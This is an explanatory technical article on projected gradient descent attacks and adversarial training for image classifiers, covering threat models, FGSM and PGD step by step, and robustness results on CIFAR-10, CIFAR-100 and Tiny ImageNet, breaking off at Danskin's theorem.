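# PGD attacks and the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks for adversarial training

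## Adversarial examples, the three datasets and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In photographs, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard algorithm for finding such alterations. Adversarial training, the defence built on PGD, trains a network on altered images that PGD generates afresh for every batch. Researchers compare the resulting networks by their accuracy on ordinary test images and their accuracy on attacked ones, mostly using three datasets of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

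### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, store each image as 3,072 bytes: 1,024 red values for a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, then 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. Each value is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Training code usually divides by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

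From these numbers the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln(0.705) ≈ 0.35. If an attacker alters the picture so that cat and dog trade logits, the network classifies it as a dog and the loss rises to 1.35. A high loss therefore goes with a wrong classification, and the attacks in this field mostly work by increasing this loss or a similar one.

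The loss depends on the network's weights and on the image's pixel values. Ordinary training holds the image fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and moves those values in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training does both in one loop. For each batch, the algorithm in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first uses the gradient with respect to the pixel values to shift the images, then uses the gradient with respect to the weights to fit the network to the shifted images.

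Most comparisons use ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. WideResNet-d-w uses the same design with d layers and about w times as many channels in each, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers with about ten times as many channels.

### The threat model and the budget of 8/255

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies how the attacker may change an image and what the attacker knows about the network. Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and any network would fail. A white-box attacker can use the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Researchers test mainly against white-box attacks because a defence that withstands them does not depend on keeping the weights secret.

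The limit on changes is usually a distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, with a maximum called the perturbation budget, ε. Two distances dominate:

ℓ∞: the largest change to any single value, max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

ℓ2: the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)²) ≤ ε

The images within the budget form a ball around x. This ball is round under the ℓ2 norm, but under the ℓ∞ norm it is a box because each value has its own interval.

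The usual setting for all three datasets is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. This lets the attacker change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 levels each, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker can change every value of every pixel at once, raising some and lowering others.

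The figure dates from 2017, when Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT used a budget of 8 levels for CIFAR-10 in the work that established training on PGD examples. It is a convention, not a measured threshold of human sight, and some papers use other budgets. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses ε = 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet, about 2.6 levels, so its robust accuracies are not directly comparable with results at 8/255. For the much larger ImageNet photographs, *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 4/255. It keeps that budget for every network regardless of input resolution, on the grounds that an ℓ∞ limit constrains each value independently of the others.

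An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the change across all the colour values together. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 128/255, about 0.5. With this budget, an attacker could change a single colour value by 128 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 2.3 levels each. A Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 values, so an even change would be about 1.2 levels each.

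### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images (per class) | Held-out images (per class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 (5,000) | 10,000 test (1,000) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 (500) | 10,000 test (100) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 (500) | 10,000 validation (50), 10,000 test (50) |

Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of an older collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky kept the classes from overlapping, so "automobile" covers saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. CIFAR-100 has finer classes, in 20 groups of five. The large carnivores group, for example, contains bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf.

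Tiny ImageNet began as coursework for CS231n, Stanford's computer vision course. The course's *Course Project* page offered a "Tiny ImageNet Challenge" to students who had no project idea of their own. Students sent their test predictions to an evaluation server, and the staff kept a class leaderboard. The images come from the 2012 ImageNet competition data, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Papers often credit the dataset to a 2015 report by Le and Yang.

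Most Tiny ImageNet "test" results are measured on the validation images because the dataset began as a contest. According to CS231n's *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*, an assignment from the same course, the staff published the labels of the training and validation images but withheld those of the test images. Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet*, a documentation page for a software library that loads the dataset, repeats the organisers' notice to the same effect. Without those labels, nobody outside the course staff can compute test accuracy. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) gives this reason for evaluating on the validation images, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) also reports on them. Most publications also report validation accuracy for the full ImageNet, because its organisers never released the test labels, in order to limit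 tuning to the test set, as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes.

Some work does not follow this custom. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports using the official training, validation and test sets. The organisers of the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a robustness contest on Tiny ImageNet, collected 5,000 new images, released 500 for development and kept the other 4,500 secret until the contest ended.

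When the validation images are used as the test set, settings have to be chosen on other images. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) set aside 50 random training images per class for this. If a paper picks its best training epoch using the same 10,000 images on which it reports accuracy, that accuracy will be somewhat too high, because the choice favours whichever epoch happened to suit those images.

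### Natural and robust accuracy

If a network correctly classifies images 1 to 8 in a set of ten test images, its natural accuracy, which many papers call clean or standard accuracy, is 80%. If a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 then makes the network misclassify images 7 and 8, six correct answers remain, and robust accuracy under that attack is 60%. Images 9 and 10 also count as failures because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy.

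Next the attacker tries ten smaller steps and defeats images 5, 7 and 8, which leaves accuracy at 50%. A black-box attack defeats images 4, 7 and 8, which also leaves it at 50%. An image is robust only if no permitted change fools the network. Together the attacks defeat images 4, 5, 7 and 8, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. If image 3 also has an adversarial example that the attacks missed, the true figure is 30% and all the figures above are too high.

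Written out for n images with correct labels y, true robust accuracy at budget ε is

1 − (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖x′_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x′_i) ≠ y_i]

where f(x′_i) is the network's answer and the bracketed term equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum is 1 as soon as a single image in the ball fools the network. Nobody can check the whole ball: even with whole-number colour values, one CIFAR image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. An attack tries a handful of them. If it finds an error, the image is certainly not robust; if it finds none, an error may still exist. Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a lower bound takes a mathematical proof that covers the entire ball.

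How loose the bound can be depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues tested many CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, among them one trained with their own method, DDG, and one trained with FGSM-PGK, the method of *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*. Both are ResNet-18 networks, and the figures are percentages:

| Training method | Natural | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | C&W | AutoAttack |
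|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | 82.67 | 68.44 | 60.44 | 59.33 | 49.86 | 48.08 |
| FGSM-PGK | 81.52 | 64.95 | 56.14 | 55.36 | 50.90 | 48.94 |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of full size ε. The number after PGD is the number of steps it takes. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, optimizes the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) describes three of them as white-box and one as black-box.

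The DDG network's robust accuracy is 68% or 48%, depending on the attack. Going from 10 PGD steps to 50 lowers it by about one point, while switching to C&W lowers it by more than nine, so running one attack for longer is a poor substitute for trying another. DDG leads the other method by 4.3 points under PGD-10 but trails it by 0.9 under AutoAttack, so robust accuracies cannot rank two defences unless the attack is named. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD pushes an image away from its true class towards any other, whereas C&W looks for the easiest wrong class, and that the sharper class boundaries of their network hinder only PGD.

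### Why CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are harder

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 the same way on all three datasets, minimising cross-entropy on PGD-10 adversarial images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Natural accuracy was 82.92% on CIFAR-10, 56.56% on CIFAR-100 and 46.32% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.74%, 25.02% and 17.07%, respectively. Lower natural accuracy explains only part of the drop in AutoAttack accuracy across the datasets, because the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack also fell, from about 56% on CIFAR-10 to 44% on CIFAR-100 and 37% on Tiny ImageNet.

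Attacks are easier when there are more classes, because an attack succeeds when any wrong logit overtakes the correct one. A CIFAR-10 image has 9 wrong classes, a CIFAR-100 image has 99, and a Tiny ImageNet image has 199. Some of the added classes are also similar to each other, such as leopard and tiger. The network also has fewer training images per class, with 500 in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have the same image size and total number of training images, but they differ in both the number of classes and the number of images per class, so these scores can't be used to separate their effects.

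A larger network recovers some of the lost accuracy. With WideResNet-28-10 and the same training recipe, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 50.96% on CIFAR-10, 27.27% on CIFAR-100 and 20.00% on Tiny ImageNet, two to four percentage points higher than with the smaller network.

The order of difficulty also depends on the threat model. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-18 with the ℓ2 budget of 128/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.36% on CIFAR-10, 39.27% on CIFAR-100 and 40.90% on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet came out slightly ahead of CIFAR-100 despite its lower natural accuracy, probably because its images are larger. A fixed ℓ2 budget is spread over four times as many values, while an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels.

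## 2013 to 2017: from one gradient step to projected gradient descent

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a network f classify an image x as a chosen wrong class l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

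Here m is the number of pixel values. The condition f(x + r) = l offers no gradient to follow, because the network's answer jumps from one class to another. They therefore minimised the sum c|r| + loss(x + r, l), in which the loss is low when the network favours class l and the constant c sets how heavily a large change is penalised. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from past gradients, and searched over c for a small change that still produced class l. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

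The method succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 of the 255 colour levels. Such harmful changes are hard to find by chance but easy to find with an optimiser. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in a small network, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made the same network misclassify every image.

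### One step with the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations per image, so it was too slow to generate fresh examples throughout training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single gradient step derived from the behaviour of linear models.

A linear model scores an image x as w·x, where w is a list of weights, so a change η adds w·η to the score. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the score increases most when every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, with weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the increase is 0.96. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.017, which is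 55 times smaller, so noise of the same size has little effect.

Deep networks are not linear, but many of their components are, or nearly so, because linear behaviour makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that the same trick would work on them with the gradient of the loss in place of w. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so almost every value of the image moves by exactly ε.

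FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.1 raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Their preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a value on the 0-to-1 scale.

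### Why the sign gives the steepest step

FGSM answers a small optimisation problem. Near the current image, the loss rises by about g·v when the attacker adds a small change v, where g is the gradient. For a step with no entry larger than α, that rise has a ceiling:

g·v = Σ_i g_i v_i ≤ Σ_i |g_i| |v_i| ≤ α Σ_i |g_i|

The step v_i = α sign(g_i) maximizes the linear approximation of the loss under an ℓ∞ limit of α. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

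An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes to all the values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·v is at most α‖g‖₂ when v has length α, and v reaches this bound when it points along the gradient. Values with larger gradient entries therefore change more. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists the one-step version as "Fast Gradient L2".

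Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set out both cases, together with the projection that returns a change δ to the allowed set when it has grown too large:

| Limit | Steepest step of size α | Projection of a change δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | α · sign(g) | set each δ_i to the nearest value in [−ε, ε] |
| ℓ2 | α · g / ‖g‖₂ | ε · δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂) |

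Projection means moving to the closest allowed point in straight-line distance. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 6 and 8. With an ℓ∞ budget of 5, the projection cuts both changes to 5. The change (6, 8) has an ℓ2 length of 10, so with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the projection halves it to (3, 4) and keeps its direction.

The attacker sets the length of both kinds of step in advance. A plain gradient step, α·g, shrinks wherever the gradient is small, and Maini and colleagues note that gradients at the original images are usually too small for such steps to make efficient progress.

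### Repeating the step

The approximation behind FGSM holds only close to the original image, yet the step goes all the way to the edge of the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, divided the journey into short steps and computed a new gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method:

x⁰ = x, xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

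Their Clip function keeps each colour value within ε of the original value and between 0 and 255. They used steps of one level, α = 1, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than are needed to reach the ε limit from the original image. The rule was a heuristic that also limited the amount of computation.

They tested the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Larger budgets reduced it little further until ε reached 32 levels, after which the changes began to make the images unrecognisable to people as well. For budgets below 48, the iterative method produced stronger adversarial images, and its finer changes left the images recognisable.

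They also introduced a targeted version, in which the attacker lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They did this partly because ImageNet contains many similar classes. An attack that only raises the loss for the correct class may make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, whereas targeting the least likely class produces larger errors, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

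*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a second study from the same group, tested these attacks on an ordinary Inception v3 at ε = 8. One step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and repeating that step reduced it to 1.8%. The basic iterative method, which only raises the loss for the correct class, reduced it to 26.4%, so repetition helped far more when the attack targeted the least likely class.

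The gap between one-step and iterative attacks was much wider for a network trained on one-step examples. It classified about 77% of unaltered images correctly and 74.5% after a single step towards the least likely class, but only 3.0% after the iterative version of that attack. The network would have looked almost perfectly robust if it had been tested only with the one-step attack.

### PGD line by line

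Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the iterative method from a random point and treated it as an algorithm for finding the change within the budget that gives the highest loss. They called it projected gradient descent, the name of a general method in optimisation. Although the attack increases the loss, they described it as descent on the negative loss. Cevher (2024), in the EPFL lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and adds that practitioners prefer repeated sign steps to true gradient steps.

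For one image x with label y, an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and k steps, the attack runs as follows:

1. Random start. Draw a change for every colour value uniformly between −ε and ε and add it to x. Set any result below 0 or above 255 to the nearest valid value.
2. Gradient. Feed the current image to the network, compute the loss for the label y and find its gradient with respect to every colour value.
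3. Signed step. Add α to each value whose gradient entry is positive and subtract α from each value whose entry is negative.
4. Projection. If a value now lies more than ε from its original value, move it back to exactly ε away.
5. Clipping. If a value lies below 0 or above 255, move it to 0 or 255.
6. Stopping. Return to line 2 until k steps are complete. An attacker who only needs to know whether the network can fail may stop at the first misclassification.
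7. Restarts. Run lines 1 to 6 again from other random points. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

Lines 2 to 4 make up the usual formula:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π is the projection onto the ball around the original image. The centre of that ball must not move. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* prints the formula with the ball centred on the current image xᵗ, which is presumably a slip: taken literally, ten steps of 2 could move a value by 20 levels under a budget of 8.

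Under an ℓ∞ budget, lines 4 and 5 can run in either order, because together they limit each value to the interval from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(255, x_i + ε). For an ℓ2 attack, line 3 uses the normalised gradient and line 4 scales down the whole perturbation. Clipping afterwards keeps the perturbation within the budget, because moving a value back into the valid range also moves it towards its original value.

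Papers credit PGD differently. Maini and colleagues describe the basic iterative method as what people now call the PGD attack, while *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* attributes PGD to Mądry's group. The 2016 method already had the signed step and the projection. The main difference is PGD's random start, which makes restarts useful because every run would otherwise follow the same path.

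### A worked example with two values

Suppose an attacker can change only two colour values, by d1 and d2, each between −8 and 8, and the loss is

L(d1, d2) = 1 − ((d1 − 5)/5)² + d2/10

The loss rises steadily with d2. It rises with d1 until d1 reaches 5, then falls, so the allowed change with the highest loss is (5, 8), where the loss is 1.80. The gradient is −2(d1 − 5)/25 with respect to d1 and 1/10 with respect to d2.

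At the starting point (0, 0), the loss is 0 and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves both values by the full budget, to (8, 8). The loss there is only 1.44, because the first value has overshot the peak. If the surface were a plane with this gradient, the loss would be 8 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.

Seven steps of size 2, also from (0, 0), take this route:

| Step | d1 | d2 | Loss |
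|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 1.76 |

At step 3 the first value passes 5 and its gradient turns negative, so it moves back to 4 at the next step and then alternates between 4 and 6. The second value reaches 8 at step 4. Each later step pushes it to 10, and the projection returns it to 8. The attack ends at (6, 8) with a loss of 1.76, above FGSM's 1.44 but below 1.80. More steps of the same size would not help, because steps of 2 from an even number never reach 5.

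A third colour value is 250 in the original image, and the loss also rises with it. The budget would allow 258, but an image cannot store values above 255. The value goes to 252, 254 and then 256, which clipping cuts to 255. Its change therefore stops at +5, and the attacker cannot use the remaining 3 levels of the budget.

A random start can lead to a higher or lower loss than starting from the original image. From (−7, 3), the first value moves through −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3 to 5, where it stays because its gradient is zero. The second value reaches 8 on the third step, and the run ends at the maximum loss of 1.80. From (−8, −8), seven steps end at (6, 6) with a loss of 1.56, because seven steps are too few for the second value to reach the edge. An attacker who runs both and keeps the better result gets 1.80.

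### Step size and number of steps

The seven-step attack fails from (−8, −8) because seven steps of 2 cover at most 14 levels, while the allowed interval for each value is 16 levels wide when ε = 8. Ten steps cover up to 20, enough to cross the interval and then settle near a peak. After a uniform random start, one value in eight begins within 2 levels of any given edge and cannot reach the opposite edge in seven steps.

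Ten steps of 1 level each were enough for Kurakin's group because their method started from the original image, where each pixel value is at most 8 levels from either end of its allowed range. A random start doubles the maximum distance a value may have to move, so the attack needs larger steps or more of them.

Larger steps make each peak harder to hit. In the example, a step of 2 eventually leaves d1 alternating between two points on either side of 5, unless it lands on 5 exactly. The nearer point is at most 1 away, which lowers the loss by at most 0.04 from its peak, while the farther one can be almost 2 away, which lowers it by nearly 0.16. An attacker can avoid part of this reduction by keeping the best image of the whole run instead of the last. Steps of 1 from (0, 0) reach (5, 8) exactly, but only after eight steps. After seven, they have reached (5, 7) with a loss of 1.70, less than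 the 1.76 that the larger steps reached after four. AutoAttack, published in 2020, handles this tradeoff by shortening its steps automatically.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 with ε = 8 to generate training images and twenty steps of 2 for their hardest test. They said that other settings did not lower the accuracy much further. The accuracies below, in percent, are for a wide residual network that they trained in three ways:

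| Training images | Natural | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Seven short steps lowered accuracy far more than one long step for every network in the table except the one trained on PGD examples, where the difference was about six points. Increasing the number of steps to 20 lowered that network's accuracy by another four points, so even testing it with the seven-step attack used in training overestimated its robustness.

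The network trained on FGSM examples scored higher under FGSM than on unaltered images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the higher score shows that FGSM is a weak attack on this network. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. The effect disappeared when they attacked with an iterative method, presumably because its changes are more varied.

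Mądry and colleagues compared longer attacks with repeated ones on an MNIST classifier trained on PGD examples, using ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and steps of 0.01. Accuracy was 93.2% under forty steps, 91.8% under a hundred steps, 90.4% under forty steps with twenty restarts, and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is too little to cross the allowed interval of 0.6. Some of the gain from restarts may therefore come from starting nearer to the edge where the attack succeeds.

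### A hundred thousand restarts

Unlike the two-value example, which has one peak, the loss of a deep network has many, and an algorithm that only climbs can stop on a low one. Earlier researchers had therefore treated the search as intractable and settled for a linear approximation such as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious the problem was by running PGD from many random points and comparing the peaks it reached.

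They ran PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both networks with ordinary training and networks trained with PGD examples. For every image, they started from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. In each case the final losses fell in a narrow band with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks but just as tightly grouped. Plots of twenty runs per image showed the loss climbing similarly from each start and levelling off after a small number of steps.

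The final images from different runs were about as far apart as two random points in the ball are expected to be, which for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8 is about 360 levels in ℓ2 distance. The directions from the original image to any two of them were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two final images, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, but even its lowest value was well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface thus has many separate peaks of almost equal height, and a run does about as well whichever one it reaches.

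Some of the adversarial changes had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM could not have found them, because it only follows the signs of that gradient.

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. According to the conjecture, no such attack will find inputs with significantly higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all of them. They argued that this mattered in practice because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods, so a defence against that class would cover the attacks then in use. They compared this with cryptography, which protects against opponents with limited computing time but doesn't guarantee protection against those with unlimited time.

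### What the conjecture left open

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated peaks much higher than the rest. If a peak occupies a region so small that 100,000 random starts all miss it, the recorded losses will be as tightly grouped as if the peak did not exist. They claimed only that first-order methods would have trouble finding such peaks. The experiment also covered just ten images and two kinds of training, which is little evidence for a claim about networks in general, especially networks whose designers have altered the gradients.

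Attacks that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they make the network misclassify an image. An image counts as robust if it stays on the correct side of the class boundary, and near the boundary a slight difference in loss can change which side it ends on. Twenty restarts of the forty-step attack lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the losses fell within narrow bands.

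Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, later proved part of what the experiment suggested: with high probability, projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. The proof applies to an untrained two-layer network with random weights, a small ℓ2 budget and a squared loss, and it uses plain gradient steps instead of signed ones. The hidden layer's width must be at least on the order of d^(5/2), where d is the number of input values, which is about 500 million for a CIFAR image. The theorem does not show that the local maxima are equally high, although the paper's analysis suggests that they are more alike when the inputs are small and the budget shrinks with them.

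In addition to the restarts, Mądry and colleagues tested their conjecture with other attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD examples had an accuracy of 46.8% against thirty steps with the C&W loss, and 45.8% against PGD-20 with cross-entropy. This gives the conjecture limited support, because they used PGD to optimise the C&W loss too, so they compared two objectives under one search method. The choice of objective matters far more on some other networks, such as Zhao and colleagues' DDG.

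The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients, and an attacker with full access to a network can use those too. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks with budgets as large as 4.5. Maini and colleagues trained a digit classifier against the same kind of ℓ∞ attack and tested it at a smaller ℓ2 budget of 2.0. Its accuracy was 68.8% under PGD, 63.9% under DDN, another gradient-based method, and 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels.

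## 2017 to 2018: training on PGD examples

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tried to train their ImageNet classifier on examples from an iterative attack. This took a lot of computation, natural accuracy fell significantly, and the network did not become robust. They suspected that robustness to so many possible inputs might require a much larger network. A year later Mądry and colleagues succeeded on smaller images, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, by training on PGD examples. For CIFAR-10 they also made the network ten times wider.

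### The min-max objective

They began with one formula for what a robust classifier should achieve:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, which for an ℓ∞ budget contains every δ that changes no colour value by more than ε. The inner maximisation is the search for the change in S that most increases the loss L on an image x with label y. E is the average over all images the classifier might be given, which training replaces with the average over the training images. The outer minimisation is the search for the weights θ that minimise this average worst-case loss.

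The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker sees the weights before choosing a separate change for each image, as in the white-box threat model. Objectives of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in 1939 and 1945.

If the highest cross-entropy loss anywhere in an image's ball is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half at every point in the ball, so no allowed change can make it misclassify the image. However, PGD may not find the highest loss, so a low loss on PGD examples does not guarantee robustness.

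Earlier defences solve the same problem with a cruder inner search. Training on FGSM examples replaces the loss with its linear approximation, whose maximum over the ball Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, use to explain what adversarial training does to a network:

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε Σ_i |g_i|

where g is the gradient with respect to the colour values. Minimising the right-hand side lowers the ordinary loss and also shrinks the gradient. On CIFAR-10 test images, they measured an average squared gradient length of 395 for a network with ordinary training and 3.8 for one trained on PGD examples. With a small gradient, small changes to the image barely move the loss, at least close to that image.

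Kurakin's group had trained on batches of 16 unaltered and 16 adversarial images, giving the adversarial ones a weight of 0.3 in the loss. Mądry's objective has no separate term for unaltered images. It still limits their loss, because each image lies within its own ball and its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss in that ball.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, list their other settings, including batches of 128 images, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and 200 passes through the training set. One update of the weights runs as follows:

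1. Batch. Draw 128 training images with their labels, and crop and flip the images at random.
2. Attack. Hold the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point in its ball and take seven PGD steps.
3. Loss. Feed the 128 altered images to the network and average their cross-entropy losses, using the original labels.
4. Update. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the weights, and move the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it.

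Lines 3 and 4 are ordinary training on the altered images. The gradient computation treats these images as fixed data and does not backpropagate through the seven steps that produced them. The next batch needs new adversarial images because the weights have changed. Later papers call the whole procedure PGD-AT.

The attack in line 2 uses no restarts, but it starts from a new random point each time training uses a photograph. This happens once per pass, so each photograph gets about 200 random starts over 200 passes. At 391 batches per pass, training takes about 78,000 updates.

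Programmers also have to choose how batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer by their mean and variance, behaves during the attack. In training mode, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so the attack on one image depends on the other 127 images in the batch. In evaluation mode, it uses running averages from earlier batches. The code for TRADES, a later training loss, runs the attack in evaluation mode, while Pang and colleagues use training mode by default. When they compared the two modes on six architectures for CIFAR-10, evaluation mode raised natural accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack by less than 0.6 points in either direction.

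### Danskin's theorem

The worst-case image depends on the weights, but the update in line 4 treats the image as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct.

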